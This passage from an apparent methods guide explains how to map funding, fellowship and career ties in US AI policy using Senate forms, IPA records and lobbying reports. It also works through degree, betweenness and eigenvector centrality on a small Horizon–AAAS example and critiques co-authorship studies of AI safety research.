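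Programs choose what to publish, just as funders do. The Brookings Institution named only some of the offices that had taken its fellows, and AAAS told POGO that its alumni directory was incomplete. The pages also change. TechCongress' *Fellowship Recruitment and Selections* lists 123 fellows, of whom 30 became full-time congressional staff, while another of the program's pages lists more than 130 fellows, of whom 35 became staff. The program has probably grown, but a researcher who keeps no dated copies cannot tell whether the figures changed because of growth or because of a correction.

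### The Senate's forms

Senators use form 41.6, the Senate Ethics Committee's *Supervisor's Report on Individuals Who Perform Senate Services* (2025), to report who pays the fellows they supervise. It covers anyone who works for the Senate at least eight hours a week, for more than four weeks in a year, on pay from outside the federal government. The form has spaces for the fellow's name, office, hours, start date, pay and source of pay. The senator must file it within a week after the fellow's first four weeks, at the end of every quarter, and within a week of the fellow's departure.

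Form 41.4, the Senate Ethics Committee's *Agreement to Comply with the Senate Code of Official Conduct*, is for fellows who work full-time for more than 90 days. Both forms go to the Senate Office of Public Records. Stretton told the House committee that anyone who wanted to read them had to go there in person.

A fellowship that lasts a calendar year should produce six copies of form 41.6 and one of form 41.4, so forms far outnumber fellows. POGO read all 2,014 forms on file in April 2016, the oldest from 1988. At the present rate of seven forms per fellowship, a complete set of 2,014 would cover fewer than 300 year-long fellowships over those 28 years. By comparison, the AAAS directory alone lists 230 Senate placements between 2008 and 2018.

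Many of the forms were also incomplete. POGO's 2018 follow-up found that about 16 percent of the report forms from 1988 to 2016 lacked the source of the fellow's pay and about 17 percent lacked the amount. Each item was missing from about 14 percent of the 442 report forms from April 2016 to July 2018. POGO's original article gave higher figures for the earlier period, 27 and 24 percent of all 2,014 forms. The follow-up may have left out form 41.4, which would explain at least some of the difference. Some of the blanks may also be legitimate, because supervisors can skip the pay questions on the current form, 41.6, when reporting a departure, so an auditor should exclude those reports before counting.

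The forms that nobody filed are a bigger problem than the blanks. POGO found them by comparing programs' alumni lists with the Senate's files.

| Program and period | Senate fellows on the program's list | With at least one form on file | With both forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE-USA, from 1974 | About 40 | 24% | — |
| AAAS, 2008–2018 | 230 | 42% | 30% |
| AAAS, 2017–2018 only | 26 | — | 50% |
| American Political Science Association, 2010–2018 | 89 | 37% | 26% |

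POGO reported that 76 percent of the IEEE-USA fellows had no form. This figure is the most striking of the three but also the least reliable, because the association's list starts fourteen years before the oldest form POGO found, and some of those fellows may have served before the surviving files begin. The other two programs' lists don't have this problem, and most of their fellows still had no form.

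The files also contain errors in the other direction. Senator Herb Kohl's office filed forms for four people that listed Kohl as the source of their pay, and at least two of the four appear to have been ordinary staff. More than 60 forms listed executive branch offices as the source. Civil servants on loan to the Senate should use a different form, 41.3, which was not open to the public when POGO looked.

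Public financial disclosures are another record of some Senate fellows, who must file the same disclosure as senior staff if their outside salary is high enough. The threshold was $124,406 in 2017. Horizon's senior fellows, who earn $190,000 or more, would probably be above today's threshold.

### The House and its payroll

The House kept no records on fellows when POGO investigated, and that does not seem to have changed. The Committee on House Administration's *Committees' Congressional Handbook* (2023), as updated in June 2026, says only that committees are "strongly encouraged" to sign a written agreement with each fellow, and does not tell them to file it anywhere. Committees must submit a public monthly report that lists their employees and salaries, and the name and dates of every civil servant on loan from an agency. The report need not list fellows, so a researcher can look up staff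 lent to a House committee by the Energy Department but not fellows paid by a foundation.

House and Senate payroll records list only people the chamber pays, so a fellow with outside funding does not appear unless an office later hires them. AGI's *FY2027 legislative branch appropriations proposals* (2026), a set of suggested reforms for Congress, notes that the House has published its spending as spreadsheets since 2016, while the Senate still publishes PDFs, often scanned. If a name from an alumni page later appears on the payroll, the office has probably hired its fellow, though the researcher should check that it is the same person.

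Companies such as LegiStorm and Leadership Connect sell directories of congressional staff, with their job titles, the subjects they cover and their contact details. These directories can include fellows whom the payroll omits, and they save weeks of work. But subscriptions are expensive, the entries go out of date quickly, and readers without a subscription cannot check them. Directories are therefore best used to find leads that can be confirmed elsewhere.

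### Records of IPA assignments

Agencies record each IPA assignment in a written agreement, usually on Optional Form 69. The agreement names the home organization and the host agency, gives the reason for the assignment, describes the job, and says who will pay for what. That is more than any congressional form contains. Agencies do not routinely publish these agreements, so a researcher has to request them under the Freedom of Information Act, as the Washington Examiner did for Ben Buchanan. The act does not cover Congress, and a federal appeals court ruled in 1996 that it does not cover the National Security Council either.

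Nobody has a complete list of people to ask about. The Government Accountability Office's *Personnel Mobility Program* (2022) compared the personnel database of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) with the records of selected agencies. The Energy Department reported 53 people who had come in on IPA assignments between fiscal year 2016 and June 2019, but the OPM database listed only one. OPM required agencies to report outsiders they formally appointed, but not those on loan from another employer, and the selected agencies used only loans.

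The agencies' own records were mostly accurate. The main exception was the Defense Department, which could not tell whether some of its components had any assignments. The agencies and military branches that could answer reported 519 incoming assignments over five years, which made up less than 1 percent of each agency's civilian workforce in every year. Most had nothing to do with AI policy, such as those of a military history teacher at West Point and a camouflage researcher.

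GAO asked OPM to collect complete figures. OPM refused, partly because of the burden on agencies, although most of the agencies GAO asked had provided their data promptly. As of May 2024, GAO had seen no change. The government once had a better idea of the total. GAO's *Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970* (1989) counted 3,996 agreements at 36 agencies over five years in the 1980s. Today a researcher has to ask each agency separately, and if an agency doesn't reply, its number of assignments is unknown rather than zero.

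### Lobbying reports

Organizations that lobby the federal government file quarterly reports under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, and anyone can search these reports online. They list the client, the amount of money involved, the issues or bills, and the chambers and agencies the lobbyists contacted, but not the individual senator or aide. People who spend less than a fifth of their time lobbying for a client do not have to register for that client, so a think tank expert who occasionally briefs congressional staff usually won't appear in the reports.

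These reports are more useful alongside placement records. POGO found that the Battelle Memorial Institute, which runs Pacific Northwest National Laboratory for the Energy Department, had lobbied on every section of the energy bill that the American Nuclear Society's fellow worked on. A fellow paid by the laboratory was also working on the bill, for Senator Maria Cantwell. This overlap is a good reason to ask more questions, but 516 organizations reported lobbying on the bill in 2016 alone, and it would be surprising if none of them employed or sponsored a fellow.

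### Turning records into ties

Coding means turning each record into a line of data about two nodes and the tie between them. Every line should include the type of tie, its start and end dates, the amount of money involved, and the source record. Coding introduces most of the errors that make a network look denser than it was.

Recording **dates** prevents the common mistake of showing positions held at different times as if they overlapped. Jason Matheny left the White House in June 2022 and joined Anthropic's trust in September 2023. A map without dates links the White House to Anthropic through him, although he never held both positions at once. The mapmaker can draw the map for a particular day or show former ties differently from current ones. If a record gives only the year, the mapmaker should enter only the year.

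Amounts need dates as well. The Washington Examiner reported that CSET received $97 million from Open Philanthropy between 2019 and 2021. That is the total of the two awards announced in those years, but the first, of $55 million, was for five years. If Open Philanthropy paid it in equal yearly parts, only about $33 million of it had arrived by the end of 2021. Announced awards and actual payments therefore belong in separate columns.

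When a funder pays fellows through an **intermediary**, the map should record two ties, one from the funder to the program and one from the program to the fellow. Many maps leave out the program and draw a line from the funder to each fellow. Horizon had eleven institutional funders in its 2022–2024 tax data. If it had 20 fellows, the records would support 31 ties, eleven to Horizon and 20 from it. Leaving Horizon out would produce 220 ties between funders and fellows, none of which anyone observed. There is also no correct way to divide the money, because Good Ventures' 39 percent share of the grants to Horizon does not mean that it provided 39 percent of each fellow's pay.

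Official forms often omit the original funder. The Asian Pacific American Institute for Congressional Studies sent four fellows to Congress in 2017 and 2018, and their forms correctly named the institute as the source of their pay. The institute's sponsors included Coca-Cola, Wells Fargo and the American Petroleum Institute, but the Senate does not require anyone to list them. Some fellows paid by a society such as IEEE-USA wrote "AAAS" instead, because AAAS had helped place them. Anyone mapping the network should copy the form's wording into one column and put the corrected source, with the evidence for it, in another.

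When an institution lends an employee to a government agency, it subsidizes the government only by the part of the cost that the agency doesn't repay. If the agreement is unavailable, the subsidy is unknown. The government repaid Georgetown for Buchanan's salary, but on other IPA assignments the agency may repay only part of the cost or none. GAO examined 53 agreements, of which 25 provided for full repayment. The Energy Department wants the home institution to bear at least 15 percent of the cost, and the institution did so in seven of the nine incoming cases that GAO reviewed. The tie between employer and employee remains in all of these cases, however much the agency repays.

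A person with several employers should be a single node with several dated ties. Someone on an IPA assignment has a home employer and a host at the same time. The House also allows several offices to share an employee, so one aide may be on three payrolls. The type of tie matters, since a salaried job, a board seat and a few days of advice are not equivalent. If duplicate entries turn "Ben" and "Benjamin" into two people, the map loses the connection between that person's employers.

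An empty cell in the data can mean that the researcher found no tie in a complete record or that no record exists, and these two cases need different codes. Senator Ron Wyden's office filed 82 fellow forms from 1997 to 2000 and none from 2001 to 2011, yet an IEEE-USA fellow worked there in 2009. The right code for those eleven years is "unknown", as it is for fellows in most House offices.

### Open funders and secretive ones

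Gaps in the records depend on how much each funder discloses. If records went missing at random, every funder would lose about the same share of its ties, and the largest would usually still look largest. But a funder that publishes its grants gives critics a ready-made list of its ties, while a donor who gives through a donor-advised fund, or a company that pays a think tank directly, may leave almost no public record. On a map of the recorded ties, the open funder will look better connected even if the secretive one supports just as many groups. Because disclosure makes funders easier to map, it also gives them a reason to disclose less.

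Suppose one fellowship program publishes the names of all 20 of its Senate fellows. A second publishes nothing, but 10 of its fellows appear in the Senate's forms. The first program looks twice as large. If the second program's fellows file at the 42 percent rate POGO found for AAAS, it has about 24 fellows. At the IEEE-USA rate of 24 percent, it has about 42. The second program is probably larger, but nobody can say by how much.

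A mapmaker can test for this by removing every tie known only from a funder's own website and keeping those found in records that all similar organizations must file. If the open funder then drops from first place to fourth, its rank depended largely on its openness. One common test instead removes a random tenth of the ties, recalculates the results, and repeats this a thousand times. It shows whether a finding would survive ordinary errors such as misspelled names, but it is a poor test for secrecy, which hides many of one funder's ties at once.

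Adding ties tests whether missing records could change the main finding. The mapmaker gives the secretive funder hypothetical grantees a few at a time and notes when the finding changes. If three extra grants would put that funder in first place, the map cannot support a claim about who is most central, but if it would take 200, the claim is fairly safe. The result also depends on where the extra ties go. Fourteen missing fellows spread across the Senate would barely change any office's position, but fourteen in two committees could make those committees the center of the map. The mapmaker should try both placements and publish the range of results.

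### Naming junior staff

Most of the people in these records are not powerful. A fellow may be in their first policy job, taking orders from a senior aide, and may never have met the original donor behind their stipend. Once a map links the fellow to a billionaire, that link may come up in every later job search. It is a weak defense to say that the name was already public, because few people would have found it on an alumni page, and the map adds an accusation that the page did not contain.

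Whether a map names someone should depend more on their responsibility than on their job title. The public may fairly hold senators, program directors and heads of think tanks to account for their decisions, so a map should name them. It can usually describe a junior fellow by role, as in "an AI fellow in the office of Senator Rounds", and the mapmaker can keep the name in a private file for editors or other researchers who want to check the work. This will not always hide the fellow's identity, but the map won't come up in a search for their name. Some fellows have senior roles, and naming them is reasonable. One fellow, paid $120,000 a year by IEEE-USA, spent almost four years with Senator Harry Reid and became his energy and transportation adviser.

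POGO has described the same case both with and without the fellow's name. Its 2016 article named a fellow from Sandia National Laboratories who had worked on an energy bill, and gave her salary. It added that she might have avoided anything to do with the laboratory. When Stretton later described the case to Congress, he left out her name and pay, and his argument for disclosure was no weaker. If a mapmaker names a fellow, the fellow should have a chance to reply before publication and an easy way to get mistakes corrected afterward. The map should also not blame fellows for other people's omissions, such as a missing form 41.6, which the supervisor, usually a senator, is responsible for filing.

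## Computing centrality, with a worked example

Once a mapmaker has coded the records as nodes and ties, software can rank the nodes in seconds. Choosing a measure of centrality takes more thought, because the same node may rank near the top by one measure and last by another.

Alex Bavelas introduced the idea of centrality in 1948, in work on communication in small groups, and supposed that people in central positions would have more influence. Two decades of experiments followed, but a 1968 review quoted in Freeman's *Centrality in Social Networks* (1978) found that they had not produced "consistent and cumulative results". Researchers had meanwhile invented many measures of centrality, and Freeman complained that for some it was hard to tell "what, if anything, they are measuring".

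Freeman started again from a star, a network in which one node is tied to every other node and there are no other ties. Nearly everyone would call the hub of a star its most central node. The hub has the most ties, lies between the most pairs of other nodes, and has the shortest total distance to the rest. Degree centrality comes from counting ties, and betweenness centrality from counting those pairs. Eigenvector centrality has a separate history and became standard in research on companies that share directors.

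### Three formulas and their assumptions

The **degree centrality** of node k is the number of ties it has:

d(k) = Σᵢ a(i, k)

Here a(i, k) is 1 if nodes i and k have a tie and 0 if they do not. In a network of n nodes, k can have at most n − 1 ties, so dividing its number of ties by n − 1 gives the share of other nodes it is tied to. This allows comparisons between maps of different sizes.

Degree measures power by counting only direct ties, so a tie to the Senate majority leader counts for as much as a tie to an intern. *Node centrality in weighted networks* (2010) points out that degree is easy to compute because it requires only a node's immediate surroundings, but that a node with many ties may still be badly placed to reach information elsewhere in the network.

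The **betweenness centrality** of k depends on the shortest paths between all the other nodes:

b(k) = Σ gᵢⱼ(k) / gᵢⱼ, added up over every pair of other nodes i and j

In this formula, gᵢⱼ is the number of shortest paths between i and j, and gᵢⱼ(k) is the number of those that pass through k. If i and j have only one shortest path and it passes through k, then k scores 1 for that pair. If they have two and k lies on one of them, k scores one half. The highest possible score is (n² − 3n + 2) / 2, which only the hub of a star reaches.

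Freeman interpreted betweenness as a "potential for control", because someone who passes messages between two others can withhold or distort them. This interpretation assumes that every pair of nodes exchanges information equally often and that the information takes the shortest path, as *Betweenness Centrality* explains. Neither assumption fits Washington well. For example, two senators who want to discuss a bill will not send messages through a fellowship program they share.

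**Eigenvector centrality** gives a node a high score if its neighbors have high scores:

λeᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ eⱼ

The score of node i is eᵢ, and λ is a constant that makes the equations solvable. Each score depends on the neighbors' scores, but a computer can usually solve the equations by repetition. It starts by giving every node a score of 1. It then replaces each score with the sum of the neighbors' scores and shrinks all the results by the same factor, repeating these two steps until the proportions between scores stop changing. This measure is based on the assumption that prominence spreads along ties, so that knowing well-connected people makes a person more prominent.

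Bonacich proposed the measure in 1972, and his *Power and Centrality* (1987) showed that this assumption can fail. In a bargaining experiment, five people were arranged in a line, and neighbors could agree on how to split 24 points, with each person limited to one deal per round. The person in the middle was the most central by every standard measure, but each of the two neighbors got about 14 of the 24 points when dealing with that person, because each could turn instead to someone at the end of the line who had no other partner. In bargaining, a tie to a weak partner is worth more than a tie to a strong one. Likewise, an office where several fellowship programs want to place fellows can be choosier than the programs.

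Each formula therefore suits only some kinds of traffic. *Centrality and network flow* (2005) sorts traffic by the routes it takes and by whether each node hands it on, copies it to one neighbor at a time or broadcasts it. Its simulations showed that the standard formulas give the "wrong" answer for traffic they were not designed for. Grant money is transferred, since a dollar that Horizon spends on one fellow cannot pay another, whereas an argument about AI licensing is copied, because the fellow who passes it on still has it. A fellow's working hours go to one office and stop there. A map that joins grants to placements includes all three kinds of traffic, so no single formula fits the whole map.

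Mathematicians have proposed many centrality measures. *Zoo of Centralities* (2025), an encyclopedia of them, lists more than a dozen versions of betweenness alone, which differ mainly in the routes they count. *Centrality Measures in Networks* (2016) proves that all the standard measures obey the same few axioms and differ only in which facts about a node's position they use. The best choice depends on the application. Betweenness helps explain the Medici's rise in Florence, while degree helps predict who will be hit first in a contagion.

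### Programs and offices

When Horizon places a fellow with Senator Heinrich, the record connects two kinds of node, a program and an office. Borgatti and Halgin, in *Analyzing Affiliation Networks*, call this a two-mode network, in which every tie runs from one kind of node to the other. Their example is a 1941 study that recorded which women in a small southern town attended which social events. The two Politico reports of 2023 give a smaller network, with two programs, eight Senate offices and ten placements.

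| Program | Heinrich | Rounds | Young | Blumenthal | Wyden | Cassidy | Kelly | Banking Committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AAAS | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Analysts often reduce such a network to one kind of node, which is called projection. To get a network of offices, they remove the programs and connect any two offices that shared one. Latapy, Magnien and Del Vecchio, in *Basic Notions for the Analysis of Large Two-mode Networks*, warn that this multiplies the links, because a program with d offices produces d(d − 1) / 2 of them. Horizon's four offices produce 6 links and the six AAAS offices produce 15. Both groups include the link between Heinrich and Rounds, which is counted once, so ten placements become 20 links. In a file-sharing network that Latapy and colleagues examined, about 56 million links became more than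 10 billion.

The projection also erases the reason for each link. Horizon's four offices would look the same if six separate programs had each placed fellows in a different pair of them, so a reader of the projection could not tell one program with one donor from six unconnected programs. The four offices also look like a close-knit group, since each has a link to the other three. Latapy and colleagues note that even a random two-mode network produces tight clusters when projected. A cluster of Senate offices found this way shows only that one program placed several fellows.

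Heinrich and Rounds gain the most in the projection, where each has a link to all seven other offices, while Young and Blumenthal have three each. A fellow from a second program made Heinrich's and Rounds's offices the hubs of the Senate network, but nothing in the reports indicates that Heinrich's staff ever discussed a fellow with Kelly's.

A shared affiliation can still be decent evidence of a relationship. Borgatti and Halgin give two reasons: people who attend the same events may get to know each other, and people who already know each other tend to go to the same events. Both reasons apply best to small groups, such as a board of directors, and poorly to a club with thousands of members. By this reasoning, it is fair to assume that Horizon fellows who trained together know one another, but much less fair to assume the same of the senators who host them.

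The mapmaker can repair the projection by giving a link more weight if the two offices share several programs, or if the program they share is small. *The dual-projection approach for two-mode networks* argues that projection need not lose important structure as long as the analyst uses both projections, in this case the one that connects offices and the one that connects programs. The programs' projection has only one link here, between Horizon and AAAS, with a strength of two because they share two offices.

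With so few nodes, it is simpler not to project. Borgatti and Halgin show how to compute all the usual measures with both kinds of node in place, provided that the highest possible scores are adjusted. An office can have ties only to programs, so its degree should be divided by the number of programs, and a program's degree by the number of offices. On that scale, Heinrich and Rounds each score 2/2, or 1.00, AAAS scores 6/8, or 0.75, and Horizon scores 0.50. An office's score is the share of available programs it used, while a program's score is the share of offices where it placed fellows, so it would be odd to conclude that Heinrich's office outranks AAAS. Borgatti and Halgin think such comparisons are easiest to interpret when both sides choose each other, as in speed dating. Fellowship matching comes close to that, but the comparison still depends on the map having only two programs.

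### A network of twelve nodes

Adding the donors lets us examine funding. We add Open Philanthropy as one node, tied to Horizon, and the five companies that helped pay for the AAAS fellows as a single node, tied to AAAS. We also add a tie between Horizon and AAAS for the $150,000 that Horizon gave to help start the AAAS program. The network now has 12 nodes and 13 ties.

The example leaves out much, including the Horizon fellows in the House, federal agencies and think tanks whom *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* also mentions. The Senate Commerce Committee is missing because its fellow had already become a regular employee. Counting it would add one to the number of offices that Open Philanthropy reached. Bordelon reports that TechCongress had fellows working on AI policy with the Commerce Committee and Senator John Thune, and that AAAS had placed more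 than 270 other fellows across Congress and federal agencies that year. Of the AAAS program's other donors, the example includes only Horizon. A serious ranking of these organizations would need at least these additions.

Degree is quick to work out by hand. AAAS has ties to the companies, Horizon and six offices, so its degree is 8. Horizon has ties to Open Philanthropy, AAAS and four offices, so its degree is 6. Heinrich and Rounds have 2 each, and the other eight nodes have 1 each. The total is 26, twice the number of ties, as it should be because each of the 13 ties is counted once at each end.

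Betweenness is easier to compute if the other nodes are grouped by the programs they are tied to. Five are tied only to AAAS: the companies, Wyden, Cassidy, Kelly and the Banking Committee. Three are tied only to Horizon: Open Philanthropy, Young and Blumenthal. Heinrich and Rounds are tied to both. Any path to or from a node with one tie must pass through that node's program, so most pairs can be counted in groups.

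| Pairs of nodes whose shortest path passes through the program | Score for AAAS | Score for Horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Two nodes tied only to this program | 5 × 4 ÷ 2 = 10 | 3 × 2 ÷ 2 = 3 |
| One such node, and either the other program or a node tied only to it | 5 × 4 = 20 | 3 × 6 = 18 |
| One such node, and Heinrich or Rounds | 5 × 2 = 10 | 3 × 2 = 6 |
| Heinrich and Rounds, who have two equally short paths | 0.5 | 0.5 |
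| Total | 40.5 | 27.5 |

The highest possible score in a network of 12 nodes is (144 − 36 + 2) / 2 = 55. AAAS scores about 74 percent of that maximum, and Horizon scores exactly half. Every other node scores 0.

Eigenvector scores have no natural unit, so we set AAAS's score to 1. In the solution, λ is about 3.39 and Horizon's score is 0.83. Heinrich's office has ties to both programs, so its score is (1 + 0.83) / 3.39, or 0.54. Wyden's office, tied only to AAAS, scores 1 / 3.39, or 0.30, and Young's, tied only to Horizon, scores 0.83 / 3.39, or 0.25.

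| Node | Degree | Betweenness | Eigenvector score | Betweenness without the $150,000 tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAAS | 8 | 40.5 | 1.00 | 40.5 |
| Horizon | 6 | 27.5 | 0.83 | 27.5 |
| Heinrich; Rounds | 2 each | 0 | 0.54 each | 12 each |
| The five companies; Wyden; Cassidy; Kelly; Banking Committee | 1 each | 0 | 0.30 each | 0 |
| Open Philanthropy; Young; Blumenthal | 1 each | 0 | 0.25 each | 0 |

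### A funder that scores zero

Open Philanthropy, the organization at the center of the 2023 controversy, comes last in this network by all three measures. Its scores are identical to those of Young's and Blumenthal's offices because each has only one tie, to Horizon. The formulas do not distinguish the organization that paid for the fellows from the offices that received them.

Open Philanthropy's betweenness is zero because a node with one tie cannot lie between two others. *Centrality and power*, a textbook chapter, describes the nodes at the ends of a line as having "no brokering power", which is true of Open Philanthropy here. But a donor at the start of a chain does not need to be a broker to have influence. Any influence its money has depends on where the money ends up, which betweenness does not measure.

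Open Philanthropy has one direct funding tie. It is connected to four Senate offices through Horizon, or to all eight offices on the map if Horizon's gift to AAAS also counts.

The right count depends on how we attribute the funding, which no fact about the Senate can settle. A count of four treats Horizon's "leftover general funds" as Horizon's own money, while a count of eight treats them as still belonging, in some sense, to the donor who had supplied most of Horizon's institutional funding. Critics of Open Philanthropy will prefer eight and its defenders will prefer one. A map can honestly give all three counts if it also mentions that the gift was small and that other donors paid for most of the AAAS program.

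Adding arrows to the ties partly solves the problem. White and Borgatti's (1994) *Betweenness centrality measures for directed graphs* extended the measure to networks whose ties have a direction, as grants do. Suppose each arrow points from the giver to the receiver, and from a program to the office that hosts its fellow. AAAS now lies on 14 shortest routes: six from the companies to its six offices, and eight from Open Philanthropy and Horizon to the four offices that only AAAS supplied. Horizon lies on nine, all of which begin at Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy still scores 0, but we can now distinguish it from Young's office because it has an arrow going out and the office has one coming in.

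### Removing one gift

Horizon's director mentioned the $150,000 tie to a reporter, but someone mapping the network from tax returns in December 2023 would have missed it because the return that listed it was not yet public. Omitting the tie would not change the ten placements or the donors.

Without the gift, Heinrich's and Rounds's offices would be the only connection between the two halves of the map. One half contains Horizon and the three nodes tied only to it, and the other contains AAAS and the five nodes tied only to it. That makes 4 × 6 = 24 pairs with one node in each half. Each pair has two equally short paths, one through each office, so each office scores 24 ÷ 2 = 12. With the gift, all 24 pairs had a shorter route through the direct tie between Horizon and AAAS, so both offices scored 0.

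The programs' own scores stay at 40.5 and 27.5 because every path from Wyden's office still passes through AAAS, and every path from Open Philanthropy still passes through Horizon.

Senators Heinrich and Rounds have thus gone from last place on betweenness to a tie for third, even though each had one fellow from Horizon and one from AAAS in both versions. A journalist with the second map might write that they were "the bridge between effective altruism and Big Tech", but would have no reason to mention them if working from the first.

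The 12 is meaningful only if something can travel from Horizon into Heinrich's office and on to AAAS. The two fellows could have talked at work, and one of them could have taken an idea back to the AAAS program, but neither report describes this. Adding arrows to the ties rules out that path, because on this map money and fellows go into a Senate office and do not come out. Heinrich and Rounds then score 0 with or without the gift, but leaving it out lowers AAAS from 14 to 6 and Horizon from 9 to 4. On the map without arrows, the same omission raises the two offices' scores.

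*A measure of betweenness centrality based on random walks*, by Newman, illustrates the same weakness with a network in which two nodes, A and B, connect two large groups and are tied directly to each other. A third node, C, is tied to both A and B. Ordinary betweenness gives C almost no credit because the direct tie between A and B is shorter than the path through C. But gossip often reaches people through a mutual acquaintance even when they could have heard it firsthand. Newman therefore replaced the shortest path with a message that moves at random, which is mathematically the same as electric current flowing through wires.

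With the gift in place, half of a current from Horizon to AAAS would flow along the direct tie and a quarter through each of the two offices. Added up over all pairs, Heinrich and Rounds score 7.25 each, compared with 14.5 without the gift. Leaving out the tie still doubles their scores, but no longer raises them from zero. Random wandering is probably a better model of talk among congressional staff than the shortest path, but it is a poor model of a grant.

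A coding choice can change the scores as much as a missing record can. The five companies share a node here because they all paid into one program. If each had its own node, the network would have 16 nodes and AAAS would have a degree of 12. AAAS's betweenness would rise from 74 to 86 percent of the maximum and Horizon's would fall from 50 to 38 percent, even though the companies gave the same amount of money. Giving Horizon's other donors their own nodes, on the same principle, would move the scores back the other way.

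AAAS ranks first and Horizon second in all of these versions, so that part of the ranking is solid. But it adds little to the table of placements, which already showed that AAAS had six of these offices and Horizon four. The surprising results, such as two senators emerging as brokers, depend on a single tie. Anyone who reports such a result should say which record it rests on.

### Who writes papers with whom

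In 2026 a group of social science doctoral students applied the same measures to AI safety research. They used 200 papers from 2015 to 2025, written by 1,815 people at 363 institutions. Two people are tied if they wrote a paper together, and two institutions are tied if their staff did. The resulting network is therefore a projection of a two-mode network of authors and papers. It covers research and contains no funders or congressional offices.

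Among institutions, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each contributed more papers than any university, but they ranked well below elite universities on eigenvector centrality. The students concluded that the labs are insular, which is reasonable as long as "central" means "collaborates widely". A paper written entirely by Anthropic's staff creates no tie between institutions, however many other researchers use it, so a lab could set the direction of the whole field and still rank low in centrality.

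Fewer than 10 percent of individual authors had more than one affiliation across the papers, but they made up over 60 percent of those above the 75th percentile for betweenness. The students inferred that a small group who move between universities and companies connects the field. Part of this pattern comes from the method. Everyone on a paper is tied to everyone else on it, so someone who appears on only one paper never lies on a shortest path between two others and always scores 0. Many authors with one affiliation probably wrote only one paper and so could not score above 0, whereas anyone who changed employers between papers wrote at least two. A fairer test would compare people who moved with people who wrote just as many papers without moving.

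Another difficulty is that papers with very long author lists can dominate the network. A paper with 101 authors, for example, creates 5,050 ties. The students therefore gave each tie a weight of 1 / √(n − 1), where n is the number of authors. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because each author of the 101-person paper still gets 100 ties with a weight of 0.1, which add up to 10, while each author of a two-person paper gets 1.

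The students asked readers to check the data before they went further, and the readers objected mainly to the choice of papers. The students had chosen the 200 papers by hand to capture what people in the field regard as its canon, starting with landmark papers and checking their choices against several reading lists. One reader replied that a single fellowship program, MATS, had contributed to about 185 papers, and that adding the papers listed by similar programs would bring the total to 400 or 500. Another pointed out that *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, one of the 200, has been cited about 5,000 times, so the canon is a small and unusual part of the literature. The students agreed that a larger collection would be a useful check and said they planned to try one.

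A related objection was about how fellowships were coded. Programs such as MATS draw mentors from universities and companies, and a fellow may list a graduate school rather than the program as their affiliation. The university then gets credit for work that the program arranged. This could explain some of the universities' high scores, and the students said they would look into it. Maps of policy have the same problem when a fellow's form lists AAAS but an engineering society paid the stipend.

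A larger study shows how much the choice of papers matters. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* examines ties between people who work on AI safety and people who work on AI ethics, using 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. More than 80 percent of collaborations stayed within one group or the other. On the students' map, over 95 percent of authors belonged to a single connected network, which led the students to describe the community as densely connected. Both findings can be true because a few papers can connect two groups that otherwise have little to do with each other. In the larger study, 5 percent of the papers accounted for more than 85 percent of the links between safety and ethics. Those papers have the same role as the $150,000 gift in the twelve-node example, and a collection that omitted them would show two separate fields.

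Both studies map who has co-authored research papers with whom, so their rankings don't measure anyone's importance in Washington. A professor can rank near the top without ever having spoken to a senator, and an aide who drafts AI bills cannot appear at all without having co-authored a paper.

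## Tracing careers between AI safety groups, AI companies and government

Jobs connect researchers to government more directly than co-authored papers do. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, has gone from the White House to an AI company and back. A map that draws one line from him to each employer will make him look like a bridge between industry and government, but it will not show the order in which he held the jobs. Most claims about the revolving door depend on that order.

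### One row for each job

Hendrix (2025), in *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy Director Michael Kratsios Testifies*, reports that Kratsios joined the first Trump administration in 2017 and became its chief technology officer in 2019. In 2021 he became a managing director of Scale AI, a data company, and by 2025 he was running the Office of Science and Technology Policy in the second Trump administration. Each job needs its own dated row in the data, like any other tie, and Kratsios's rows show him entering government, leaving and returning.

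These moves raise different concerns. People who enter government may favor their old employer or see problems the way it does. People who leave take contacts and inside knowledge, and may have tried to please their next employer while still in office. Someone who goes back and forth raises both concerns, and an employer that expects an employee to return can treat the years in government as an investment. Ben Buchanan's IPA assignment was different because Georgetown kept paying him while he worked at the White House.

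A missing end date does not mean that the person still holds the job, so it is safer to enter the last date on which a source confirms the post than to write "present". Biographies compiled after the fact can also miss people. Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi (2014), in *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?*, searched an online directory for about 37,000 lobbyists who had worked between 1999 and 2008, and found about 14,000. Because they had downloaded the directory in 2009, they matched roughly two-thirds of the lobbyists from the last years but under 40 percent of those from the first. A list of AI policy people taken from today's staff pages would likewise miss those who have left the field. It would make the revolving door look more common than it is, because it would omit people who moved once and never came back.

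### Expertise, contacts and the next job

A company may hire a Senate aide for the aide's knowledge of a subject or for the aide's connections in the Senate. Aides who hope for such an offer may also work differently before they leave. A list of the jobs someone has held looks the same in all of these cases. Most research that tries to distinguish them studies lobbyists, because lobbying firms must report what each client pays.

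Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2010), in *Revolving Door Lobbyists*, studied what happens to a lobbyist's revenue when the senator they once worked for leaves office. The lobbyist knows as much about drug patents or Senate procedure as before, but has lost a contact in power. The study followed former congressional aides at lobbying firms in half-year periods from 1998 to 2008. It compared each lobbyist's revenue with their own earlier revenue, and with that of lobbyists from the same party and chamber whose former bosses were still in office.

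The study included 88 lobbyists who had worked for a senator who then left office. Their revenue fell by an average of 24 percent, or about $182,000 a year for a typical lobbyist. Revenue had not been falling beforehand. It dropped in the first half-year after the senator left and was still about 20 percent lower three years later. The loss was 36 percent if the senator had sat on the Finance Committee and 31 percent for Appropriations, with no measurable loss if the senator had sat on neither. The average effect of a House member leaving was too small to distinguish from zero, although former aides to members of the tax-writing Ways and Means Committee lost 35 percent.

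This is strong evidence that clients pay for contacts, but the $182,000 is a share of the full value of contracts the lobbyist worked on, often with colleagues, rather than the lobbyist's own pay. A lobbyist may also know things that are useful only with one senator, such as which arguments that senator finds persuasive. This knowledge loses its value at the same time as the friendship, so the study cannot separate their effects.

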